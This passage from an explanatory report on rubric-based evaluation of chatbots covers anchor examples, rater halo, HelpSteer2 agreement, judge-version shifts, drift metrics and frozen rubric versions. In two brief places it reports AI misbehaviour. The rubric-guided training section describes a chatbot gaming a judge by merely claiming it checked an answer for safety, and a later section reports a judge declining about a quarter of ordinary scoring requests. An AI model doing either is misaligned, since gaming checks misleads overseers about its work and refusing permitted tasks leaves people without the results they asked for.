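| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 points |

The repeat runs, on about a tenth of the texts, show that random variation accounts for much of the difference between the two methods. The small gains from a single call came largely from one collection of learner essays. Without those essays, the changes in accuracy were −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2 points, none clearly different from zero. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as a single call.

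Accuracy here means agreement with human labels, which may contain halo too. If HelpSteer2's annotators based an answer's correctness score on how helpful they found it, a judge that scored the two separately would look less accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the three judges matched the HelpSteer2 labels 39% to 55% of the time, while a baseline that gave fixed scores without reading the answers matched them 60% of the time. This gap may be due as much to the labels as to the judges.

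Switching from scoring all dimensions in one call to scoring each in its own call can also cause drift. When Feuer and colleagues scored dimensions in isolation in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, the scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Scores from before and after the switch would not be comparable.

### Omitted criteria, overlaps and final weights

A list of dimensions can leave out something raters care about. HelpSteer has no score for tone, so an annotator who found an answer rude could only ignore the rudeness or take points off another dimension, such as helpfulness. The other four dimensions leave 27% of the variance in helpfulness unexplained. This could be due to random error, changing weights or qualities missing from the list, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

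Adding more criteria may help, but raters have to agree on them. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 931 criteria for answers from three AI research tools. Each criterion had a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3. Agreement was 74% on the weight-1 criteria and 81% on the others.

The judges also agreed least about the top-ranked tool. *Autorubric* reports kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, as 0.65 for the weakest tool and 0.40 for the strongest. On the strongest tool's core criteria, it was 0.31. Kappa can be low just because an answer meets nearly every criterion, which makes chance agreement more likely. Still, the result suggests that a long checklist may not help developers separate two good models.

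Criteria can also overlap. In the prompt for *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, "correctness" includes freedom from typos and compliance with formatting instructions. According to the prompt, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. The "style" criterion also favors answers without unnecessary or long lists. A rambling answer could therefore lose points on three dimensions, so a preference for brevity affects the scores before anyone chooses a weight for it. The prompt includes an instruction not to mix criteria, but the overlapping definitions make it difficult to follow.

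How much a dimension affects a ranking depends on how widely its scores vary between models, as well as on its weight. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and presentation 0.2. If the models' average correctness scores fall between 8.0 and 8.3, correctness can change the total by at most 0.18. If their presentation scores range from 5 to 9, presentation can change it by 0.8 and will usually decide the order. In the 2024 study by Feuer and colleagues, most models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could barely have affected their ranking whatever its weight.

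A developer can prevent a judge from choosing its own weights by calculating the total with a fixed formula. The total then depends only on the dimension scores, but it includes any halo in them. In the first example, presentation had a weight of 0.2, so one extra point for a tidier layout should add 0.2 to the total. If the rater's good impression also adds half a point each to correctness and completeness, the total rises by another 0.25 and 0.15. The tidier layout then adds 0.6 in all, three times the intended amount.

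## What do anchor examples fix, and what can they distort?

Even when a fixed formula sets how much correctness counts towards a total, raters can disagree about what a 3 for correctness means. One rater might give a 3 to an answer with a small error, while another gives it a 1. An anchor example, a sample answer with an agreed score, shows both raters where such an answer belongs on the scale. But raters also see the example's length, layout and tone, and may start to reward answers that share them.

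### From essay marking to job appraisals

Exam boards use anchors to mark essays. Before marking begins, experts read student work and agree on a score for each piece, a process called range-finding. The pieces that best illustrate each score become the anchor papers. For the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American schoolchildren, the experts start with 200 student responses per question, according to NCES, the government agency that runs it. A committee of educators and subject specialists reviews the chosen papers and uses them to refine the scoring guide, so the anchors can change the rubric as well as illustrate it.

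In the training that NCES's *Training Packets* (2008) describes, the trainer reads the scoring guide to the scorers and then takes them through the anchor papers. The scorers then mark sets of 10 to 12 practice papers on their own. According to NCES's *Practice Sets*, these include, for example, a high 2 and a low 2, as well as papers on the border between two scores. The borderline papers are probably the most useful, because scorers rarely disagree about the clear cases.

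Psychologists developed a similar tool for rating employees. On older forms, a supervisor rated a trait such as leadership on a line, with little explanation of what each point meant. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) traces an alternative, behaviourally anchored rating scales, to work by Smith and Kendall in 1963. To build such a scale, researchers collect descriptions of especially good and bad work, which groups of employees then review. The finished scale usually has five to nine points, with examples of behaviour around each. On a scale for handling complaints, "offers a remedy before the customer asks" might sit near the top and "interrupts the customer" near the bottom.

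### What experiments found

Changing the anchors can change the scores even if the rubric stays the same. In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), two groups of raters scored the same writing samples with the same rubric. One group had anchor papers from the students' own grade, and the other had anchors from three different grades. The ratings differed in level and in rank order, which the researchers attribute to the anchors. If one group had only been harsher overall, the rank order would have stayed the same. A developer who replaces old anchors with answers from a stronger model could cause a similar shift.

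Anchors can also bias ratings towards the behaviour they describe. Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate the lecturer. The scales included examples of good or bad behaviour that occurred on the tape but were not typical of the lecture. Ratings moved towards those examples, whether people read the scale before or after watching. The researchers concluded that the anchors probably distorted what people remembered rather than what they noticed while watching.

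Someone rating a chatbot can reread the answer, so memory should matter less, but a rater could still make a similar mistake. If the anchor for the top score advises the user to see a doctor, a rater may recognise the same advice in a poor answer and score it too highly.

A follow-up, *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1989), tested whether changing the anchors for one dimension affected others. It found no such effect in either of two studies, and concluded that this bias would not matter much for performance ratings in organisations. This is reassuring for a rubric with many separate dimensions, but less so for a single helpfulness score, which has no other dimensions to dilute the effect.

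Anchors do not seem to eliminate halo. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) tested scales with behavioural anchors, scales for the same dimensions without anchors, and scales for dimensions the researchers had chosen in advance. Leniency and halo appeared in all the ratings. This makes sense because an anchor defines what a score on one dimension means but doesn't stop a rater from forming an overall impression first.

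The evidence on agreement is less direct. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (2010) cites two earlier estimates for workplaces where several people rate the same employee. Effects specific to the individual rater accounted for 58% of the variance in one and 72% in the other, and such effects have persisted despite many kinds of intervention. But colleagues see an employee in different situations, while raters of a chatbot can all read the same text, so anchors may improve agreement more in AI evaluation than they did in offices.

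### Examples and reference answers for AI judges

Developers can put scored examples in a judge's prompt, much as a trainer shows anchor papers to a scorer. They can also supply a reference answer, which shows what a good response to the question contains. Or they can withhold a set of human-scored answers from the judge and use it afterwards to correct the judge's scale.

Lail and Markham (2026) found in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* that adding examples to the prompt helped only a little in their test. GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each of 1,753 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a result as correct only if the best answer scored highest without a tie.

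| Prompt | Accuracy, one score per answer | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a scored bad answer to another question | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With a one-sentence criterion for the type of question | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Showing the judge a scored good answer raised single-score accuracy only to 72.4%. An example from a different category of question worked equally well, so any benefit probably came from the judge using the scale more consistently. Averaging eight scores also makes scoring more consistent, which would explain why adding the example to the average helped very little. The one-sentence criterion still helped, perhaps because it gave the judge information about what to value, which repeated scoring could not provide.

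This test of anchors was limited. GPT-5.4 had assigned the example's score itself, so the example could not provide a human standard. The test also compared answers to the same question, so an anchor that raised all four scores equally would not have changed accuracy.

Putting a score in the prompt also risks biasing the judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines judges that see a score from an earlier evaluation. In part of the study, the researchers choose that score at random, so it contains no information about the answer and the judge should ignore it. An anchor example differs because its score belongs to a visible answer, but the number could still influence the judge.

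Prometheus, an open model trained specifically as a judge, relies heavily on reference answers. Its prompt includes a description of each score from 1 to 5 and a reference answer that would earn a 5. For a maths problem, the reference gives the judge the correct result, which it might otherwise get wrong. For a request with many good answers, such as a wedding toast, the reference shows only one of them. The judge may then take points off a shorter or less formal toast just for differing from the reference.

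In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that scores distinguished AI systems more reliably under a setup that included reference answers. Under a general 0–5 rubric, differences between systems accounted for 4.8% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench questions. With MT-Bench's own prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers, they accounted for 8.4%, and the number of judges needed to reach a conventional reliability threshold fell from 18 to 3. All three features changed at once, so the reference answers may not have caused the improvement. The clearer differences also may not reflect helpfulness, because a judge that rewards length will also separate long-winded systems from brief ones.

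### Why HelpSteer2's annotators agreed more

Agreement between HelpSteer2's annotators rose sharply while NVIDIA was collecting the data. Wang and colleagues measured it with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
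| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

One of the improvements was to clarify edge cases, much as borderline anchor papers do. For instance, annotators learned how to score helpfulness when the user's instructions were unclear, and whether to consider earlier messages when scoring coherence. These clarifications may have contributed to the rise from 0.465 to 0.706, but so may the other improvements.

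But quality control tightened at the same time. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the contractor removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. When the first three helpfulness ratings of an answer differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the researchers kept the three closest of the five ratings.

Selecting ratings in this way raises agreement even if nobody's judgement improves. Suppose three annotators rate an answer 1, 2 and 4, and two more rate it 3 and 4. The closest three ratings are 3, 4 and 4. These differ by at most 1 point and average 3.7, compared with 2.8 for all five, although no annotator has changed their rating. The final filter, which removed answers whose remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, had a similar effect. Agreement rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness but only about 0.01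 for complexity and verbosity.

To measure the effect of the clarifications, the researchers would have needed to give the old and new guidelines to similar groups of annotators and keep every rating. They made all the changes together, which was reasonable because their aim was to produce good training data.

Filtering annotators for agreement can also strengthen a bias that most of them share. If nine annotators out of ten reward long answers, the tenth will often disagree, and a filter that removes "untrusted" annotators may remove the only one who ignores length. Clearer guidelines can strengthen a shared bias too, if annotators learn from the examples to look for the same surface features.

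Some qualities are also much easier to agree on than others. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers scored 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria. Agreement on the readers' average total was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. AI-written essays beat student essays by 18.35 points out of 100, and 44.7% of that lead came from spelling conventions and suitable register. The students did best on creative content. These figures are rough because there were only six student essays and the readers had helped to write the rubric. Still, a developer would have learned little from the high agreement on the total about whether the readers could recognise creativity.

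### Correcting a judge's scale afterwards

A human-scored set can correct a judge without appearing in its prompt. In the simplest method, a developer calculates the average difference between the human scores and the judge's, then adds this offset to every new score. Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese practice essays from the audit of 12 judges. The essays are scored from 0 to 1,000, and Sunkavalli used root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight.

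| Human-scored anchors | Average error on other essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| 10 | 167 points |
| 30 | 162 points |
| 100 | 160 points |

The first ten anchors did most of the work. If the judge's errors have a spread of *s* around their own average, and the developer estimates the offset from *n* randomly chosen anchors, the expected error is roughly

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

With *s* at 160 points, this gives 168, 163 and 161 points for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, very close to the audit's results. More anchors make the offset more precise but cannot reduce *s*.

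A judge's harshness is a poor guide to how much error will remain after correction. The error left after a perfect correction is the square root of the difference between the squared original error and the squared average offset.

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Original error | Error without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 183 | about 180 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 216 | about 157 |
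| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 243 | about 153 |

Sonnet was the harshest of the 12 judges, but it would have the smallest error once an offset corrected its scores. Llama's scores were nearly right on average, so an offset hardly helps. Its errors come mostly from ranking the essays differently from the human markers.

Errors of that kind matter most near a pass mark. Judged against the human scores with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, at first wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified 26% of the essays. The correction raised every score, so many more good essays passed, but so did more weak ones. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the human scores, because each practice essay had only one set of them.

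An offset also can't correct a judge that uses too little of the scale. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Chance errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern. In a fairer check on four sets of English essays, the pattern remained in two, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. A correction that stretches the scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154 points, but the gain over a simple offset was too small to be sure of.

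The most important limitation of an offset for hidden preferences is that it shifts every score by the same amount. A judge on a ten-point scale might score every long answer 1 point too high and every short one 1 point too low. If 80% of the answers are long, its scores are 0.6 points too high on average. Subtracting 0.6 leaves long answers 0.4 points too high and short ones 1.6 points too low. The root-mean-square error falls from 1.0 to 0.8, so the judge looks more accurate, but long answers keep their 2-point advantage. To see that advantage, the developer would have to compare the errors on long and short answers separately.

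### Redesigning a bad anchor set

In an invented example, three friends have a restaurant bill of £90, and one of them had only a £15 starter. A user asks a chatbot how to split the bill fairly and add a 10% tip. The right shares are £16.50, £41.25 and £41.25. A team chooses the following anchors for a scale from 0 to 4.

| Score | Content | Length | Layout | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (every anchor) | Correct shares | About 200 words | Headings and a table | Warns that the bill may already include service |
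| 2 | Forgets the tip | About 80 words | A short list | None |
| 0 | Splits the £90 equally, without a tip | 15 words | One sentence | None |

Each score is defensible, and such a set could easily arise by accident if the best available model also wrote the longest answers. But a rater can't tell from it whether the top anchors got a 4 for arithmetic, length, layout or caution. Scoring only for correct shares would fit every anchor, and so would scoring only for length. A 15-word answer with the right shares would score high under the first rule and low under the second, while a 200-word formatted answer that splits the bill equally would score low under the first and high under the second.

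The redesigned set separates these qualities. The team writes the answer in four styles.

| Length | Layout | Warning about service | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Plain | Yes | One sentence with the shares, and one with the warning |
| Short | Formatted | No | A three-row table |
| Long | Plain | No | Two paragraphs that explain the calculation |
| Long | Formatted | Yes | Numbered steps, a table and the warning |

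The team then makes three versions of each style, for 12 anchors in total: one with the correct shares, one that forgets the tip and one that splits the bill equally. It changes as little else as possible between versions. At every score, half the anchors are short and half long, half are plain and half formatted, and half include the warning. A rater who compares the three versions of a style can see that the score is supposed to reward task success.

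The question has to suit both a short and a long answer. A long answer can earn a 4 here because some people will want to see the working, but 200 words would be excessive for a question about the capital of Peru. If the team does want length to count, it should say so in the rubric, where anyone can read that preference and dispute it. Oregon's guide for scoring student writing, for example, added a "too short" rule because some fluent papers had too few sentences to show that the student had met the standard.

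The set also needs real answers, since edited ones can't cover everything a chatbot might write. In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022), the testing organisation ETS recommends examples that show a variety of styles and lengths at each score, along with unusual responses that raters may find hard to score. Several experts should agree on each example's score, because an anchor without a clear consensus can cause errors.

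Experts can also prefer long answers, so the team should shuffle the 12 answers and have the experts score them without seeing the intended scores. If the experts rate long versions higher than short ones with the same figures, the team can decide, before any annotator sees the anchors, whether that preference belongs in the rubric.

A balanced set like this is good for teaching raters but unsuitable for calculating an offset. On a set with equal numbers of long and short answers, the judge that favours long answers would have an average error of zero, so the developer would see no need for a correction, even though the judge scores real answers 0.6 points too high. To calculate the offset, the developer needs a separate random sample of real answers, and can re-score it later to check for drift.

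## Why do standards move while the wording stays the same?

Rubric drift can happen without an edit to the rubric, because raters can reinterpret its wording and companies can replace a judge model. New answers can also change what a criterion distinguishes, even when the rater applies it the same way.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models decide what counted as a good output. In the starting task, GPT-3.5 Turbo read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet, and described each entity in a sentence. The participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and then looks for automatic checks that match those marks. They had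 up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Shankar and colleagues observed two kinds of criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a rule that extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after reading more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns.

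If a grader writes down a new criterion, the rubric shows the change, but it may not show that the grader has started to interpret an old criterion differently. Suppose a criterion asks for proper nouns, and of 100 outputs, 60 contain only proper nouns and another 25 contain mostly proper nouns. If the grader at first passes only the 60 and later accepts the other 25 as well, the pass rate rises from 60% to 85%, although the outputs and the criterion's wording are the same.

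The participants needed criteria in order to grade, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading. Two of them chose to grade some outputs before writing any criteria, and one found rules that the original prompt had not included. But participants who graded first still refined their criteria later. Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grades don't prove that a grader's standard has stayed the same.

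Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on final criteria given more time, because they were adapting the criteria to the outputs they saw, and a different model would make different mistakes. They compare this to teachers who revise a rubric halfway through a pile of assignments and then regrade the earlier ones. Their view seems plausible, but each session lasted little more than an hour, and they did not measure how many grades changed.

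People can reinterpret "helpful" more easily than "proper noun". In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds, and some confused usefulness with relevance to the topic or with general credibility. They also relied on cues such as length and number of references.

### Learning from an answer or being swayed by it

Changing a criterion after reading some answers can improve it. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs to write criteria for AI answers to three prompts in each field. Participants first wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three answers. One dietitian ruled out paleo and carb-cycling diets after an answer recommended them. The dietitian's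 idea of good advice had probably not changed, but the answer contained a mistake that the original criteria did not cover.

Other additions are harder to interpret. Before reading any answers, the dietitians and teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian wanted a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations. The experts may have realised that layout matters to readers, or they may just have liked the layout they saw. In the second case, the models' usual formatting became part of the standard for judging them.

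Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change is genuine criteria drift and how much is a response to the particular outputs. They compare the second possibility to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of a general pattern. One test would be to show two groups different answers and then have both grade the same new batch. If their grades differed, the answers they had read earlier would be the likely cause. Neither this study nor the one with tweets included such a test, and neither asked people to grade the same answers again weeks later.

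### The same idea, rated twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had people rate the same idea twice. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University each rated seven research ideas from 0 to 10, then rated a second set of seven after a median of 23 days. An AI system had written six of the ideas in each set. The seventh was a control, a human-written idea from a published paper close to the rater's own field. This idea was the same in both sets, and the raters did not know that one would repeat.

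The control's average rating rose by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The rise is not statistically significant, so the word "drifts" in the paper's title is stronger than this result supports. There is stronger evidence that individual ratings are unstable, since one person's rating of the control had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than noise. But this instability is different from drift, which would move ratings in a common direction rather than some up and others down.

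The participants had scored each idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity. The researchers also estimated how much each dimension counted towards the overall rating, and found no significant change between rounds. If standards did move, the raters probably became more lenient overall rather than starting to value different things.

Between the two rounds, the researchers adjusted the AI system to match the first round's ratings. For each participant, the system then chose six ideas from the same pool of 100 that had supplied the first six. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but ratings of the unchanged control rose by more. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change in rating for the control from their change in rating for the AI ideas, the gain of 0.29 became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Nearly half of the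 AI ideas appeared in both rounds, so the researchers repeated the comparison without them. Subtracting the control's change then reduced the gain from 0.57 to 0.12, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The correction removes the evidence that the system improved, but the system may still have improved, since the corrected interval includes the original gain of 0.29. Each person rated only one control idea, and subtracting a single noisy rating makes the result noisier. The method also assumes that a change in someone's view of a published human idea carries over to unfamiliar AI ideas.

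A separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, and their ratings rose by an average of 0.13 points (interval −0.24 to 0.51). Zhang and colleagues treat this as exploratory evidence that repeating the survey does not raise ratings by itself. The result also gives little support to the idea that researchers were becoming more lenient in general. Seeing new AI ideas in the second round may have made the human-written control look better by comparison, but the study was not designed to separate these explanations.

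### New versions of a judge

A judge model that scores each answer in a separate request cannot be influenced by the answers it scored before, but it can still give the same answer different scores. *Beyond Drift* attributes this to "dimension drift", in which a judge that reasons freely applies different implicit criteria each time. The paper proposes choosing specific questions before scoring, which made judges more consistent on six benchmarks.

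Scores can also change by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges, this setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation in a judge's repeated scores. A judge that gives the same answer a 3 and then a 4 therefore may not have changed its criteria.

Replacing the judge has a more lasting effect. The audit tested five version changes on the same 977 Portuguese essays with the same rubric. The table uses the 1,000-point scale, and a positive shift means the newer judge is more lenient. Sunkavalli calculated the shifts from unrounded averages, so they can differ by a point from the differences between the averages shown.

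| Change of judge | Average difference from human scores | Shift | Agreement with human scores (kappa) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
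| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, but they did not all go in the same direction. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next.

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity would change while agreement with human scores stayed level. Instead, agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. In the table, agreement rose when a new version of a judge moved closer to the human average and fell when it moved away, probably because this version of kappa tends to fall when a judge's scores are far from the human ones. Llama went from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too harsh, which left it about as far from the human average as before.

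Correlation, a common measure, ignores a constant difference between two sets of scores. The correlation with human scores changed by no more than 0.03 in any of the five cases, so a team that checked only correlation would have missed even the 133-point drop. The measure used in the prediction did show the drift.

These numbers should not be applied to chatbots, because they come from essays and a judge's severity depends heavily on the task. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five skill scores on the same essays, severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, slightly more than the 133-point drop, which was 0.74. Direct evidence from chat is more limited. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge of chatbot answers, scores rose by between 0.03 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

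We also can't tell from a shift in severity whether the judge now weighs qualities differently. Sonnet 4.6 might score every essay about 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, or it might penalise weak arguments much more and treat spelling about the same. The second is possible even though the correlation with human scores held steady, because two judges can each match people moderately well and still disagree about which essays are best.

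In Zhang and Yang's study of research proposals, Gemma 4 gave lower scores than Gemma 3 in one range of quality and higher scores in another. Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly every proposal the same score but still distinguished between items in a code review test. A judge can therefore work well on one task and fail on another after the same update.

A newer judge may score differently because it has more information about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave old and new versions of two judges the same facts about each proposal. If a difference in information had caused the gap between versions, the gap should have mostly closed. It shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a reduction of more than about 0.14. Most of the difference seems to come from how the versions turn the same information into a score.

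### When the answers change

A criterion can lose its influence even if the rater's standard never moves. Suppose a rubric asks whether an answer is coherent, yes or no. If 30% of answers are incoherent, the criterion separates 42% of randomly chosen pairs, because one answer passes and the other fails. The general formula is

share of pairs separated = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of answers that fail. If a better model reduces *p* to 2%, the criterion separates only about 4% of pairs. Something else has to decide the other 96%. It could be accuracy, but it could also be length or layout.

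When answers stop differing in coherence, as in HelpSteer2, coherence can explain less of the difference between scores even though raters give it the same weight as before. A developer who looks only at which answers win might then wrongly conclude that raters have started to care more about length.

A rater can also change the standard in response to better answers. Once every answer is readable, for example, the rater may save the top coherence score for elegant writing.

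Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a similar problem in training. A judge scores a chatbot's answers against a rubric, and the chatbot learns to raise those scores. As the chatbot improves, a criterion such as "factual accuracy" may go from catching obvious falsehoods to catching small slips. The chatbot may also learn to satisfy the words of a criterion without doing what the rubric's writers wanted, for example by saying that it has checked an answer for safety. If the developers also keep training the judge, it may begin to apply the same words differently.

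Shan and Shao call this semantic drift. Their most direct example comes from a system called EvoLM, where a vague instruction to ensure mathematical accuracy became a check that the answer was 144. But EvoLM kept rewriting its rubric, so the example shows criteria becoming more specific, not fixed wording changing its meaning.

### Measuring drift with a correlation

To detect semantic drift, Shan and Shao propose having the judge score a fixed set of answers at the start of training and again later. For each criterion, the measure is

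drift = 1 − corr(*s*ₜ, *s*₀)

where *s*₀ stands for the original scores, *s*ₜ for the scores at a later step *t*, and corr for their correlation. If the judge still ranks the answers in the same order, the rank correlation is 1 and the drift is 0. Shan and Shao say that the measure still needs testing on real training runs.

The invented example below shows what it can and can't detect. One later judge subtracts two points from every answer. Another adds three points to long answers and subtracts two from short ones.

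| Answer | Length | Original score | Two points harsher | Favours long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B | Long | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| C | Short | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | Long | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| E | Short | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Drift | | | 0 | 0.5 |

The drift figures use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the answers:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

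Here *n* is the number of answers and *d* is the change in an answer's rank. The harsher judge keeps the original order, so every *d* is 0, the correlation ρ is 1 and the drift is 0, although the average has fallen by two points. The other judge moves answer A from first place to third, B from second to first, C from third to fourth and D from fourth to second. The squared changes add up to 10, so ρ and the drift are both 0.5, although the average is unchanged.

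The correlation therefore doesn't reflect a uniform change in severity, and the average may not reflect a change in weighting, so a developer who needs to detect both kinds of change has to check both measures. A correlation below 1 may also only reflect noise. If a judge scores the same answers twice on the same day and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6, measured drift will be about 0.4 before anything has changed. Scoring the fixed set twice at the start would show how much of the later figure to expect from chance.

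The measure also can't detect every cause of semantic drift that Shan and Shao describe. The reference answers never change, so their scores can change only by chance or because the judge has changed. If the chatbot learns to add empty safety statements to its new answers but the judge stays the same, the measure will show no drift.

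## What does a frozen rubric version protect?

A developer who wants to know whether this month's chatbot is better than last month's has to score both in the same way. A frozen rubric version is a numbered copy of everything that affects the score, which nobody edits after its release. It has to include more than the rubric's wording, because people reinterpret criteria and new judge models score the same answers differently. If the developer scores both chatbots' answers with the same version, a difference between their scores should come from the answers or from chance. The scores can still be wrong, but in the same way for both chatbots.

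### What to freeze

| Part | What to save | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The full text, with every definition and scale point | Change which qualities earn credit |
| Judge prompt | Every word, the order of the parts and the required reply format | Move scores even if the rubric is the same |
| Judge | The dated model version and the software that runs it | Change severity or the weight on each quality |
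| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and number of repeated scores | Make scores more or less consistent |
| Anchors | The example answers and their agreed scores | Move scale points or reward a different style |
| Aggregation | Weights, rounding and any correction for severity | Change the total without changing the dimension scores |
| Refusals and failures | The score for a chatbot's refusal, and what to do if the judge gives no score | Change which answers the average covers |

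*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that freezes many of these parts together. A language model first turns a written rubric into a bundle with a checklist, score anchors and rules for citing evidence from the text. The system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the bundle, and uses the same bundle for every text. It fits a formula for converting checklist results into scores to 200 human-scored examples, then leaves the formula unchanged.

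To test the effect of locking, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reinterpret the original rubric during scoring. Agreement with human scores fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The uncertainty in each comparison is about as large as the drop, so this is only modest evidence that locking improves accuracy.

Hong and colleagues also warn that a locked bundle can preserve the faults of a vague or incomplete rubric. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu edited answers to two rubric-based benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench. Scores fell sharply when the edits reversed the meaning of sentences, but edits that added irrelevant material often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%. Freezing either benchmark would make its scores easier to compare but would not fix this weakness.

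### Why the text alone is not enough

The 133-point drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet happened with the same essays and the same rubric. Sampling settings also affect how consistent the scores are. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts five times on five judge models. Agreement between the runs, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.89 with the temperature close to zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. But averages can be much steadier than individual scores. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges, the same change in temperature moved no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000. A developer who looks only at averages over many answers may therefore not notice the effect of temperature, while one who uses single scores to choose training examples could end up with a different selection.

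The software around the judge matters too. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the coherence of 250 summaries, then repeated the identical prompts. The model repeated its rating 99.8% of the time when called directly, but only 68.4% of the time when called through an agent harness, software that sent the summaries in batches of 50 and didn't let the researchers set the temperature. The comparison can't show which of these differences caused the drop, but the model's name alone clearly didn't fully describe the judge.

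Judges sometimes give no score. When asked to choose the more relevant of two passages, a Claude Sonnet judge in the same study declined about 25% of the requests and gave an unreadable reply to another 22%. A team that drops these cases and one that counts them as ties could report quite different results from the same replies.

Even a careful freeze can miss something that affects the score. Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, fixed the software environment for each task. But the tasks could use the internet, and Terminal-Bench (2026) found that outside material had changed for nine of the 89 tasks. A judge that searches the web to check facts would have the same problem unless the team saved the search results.

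### How much wording matters

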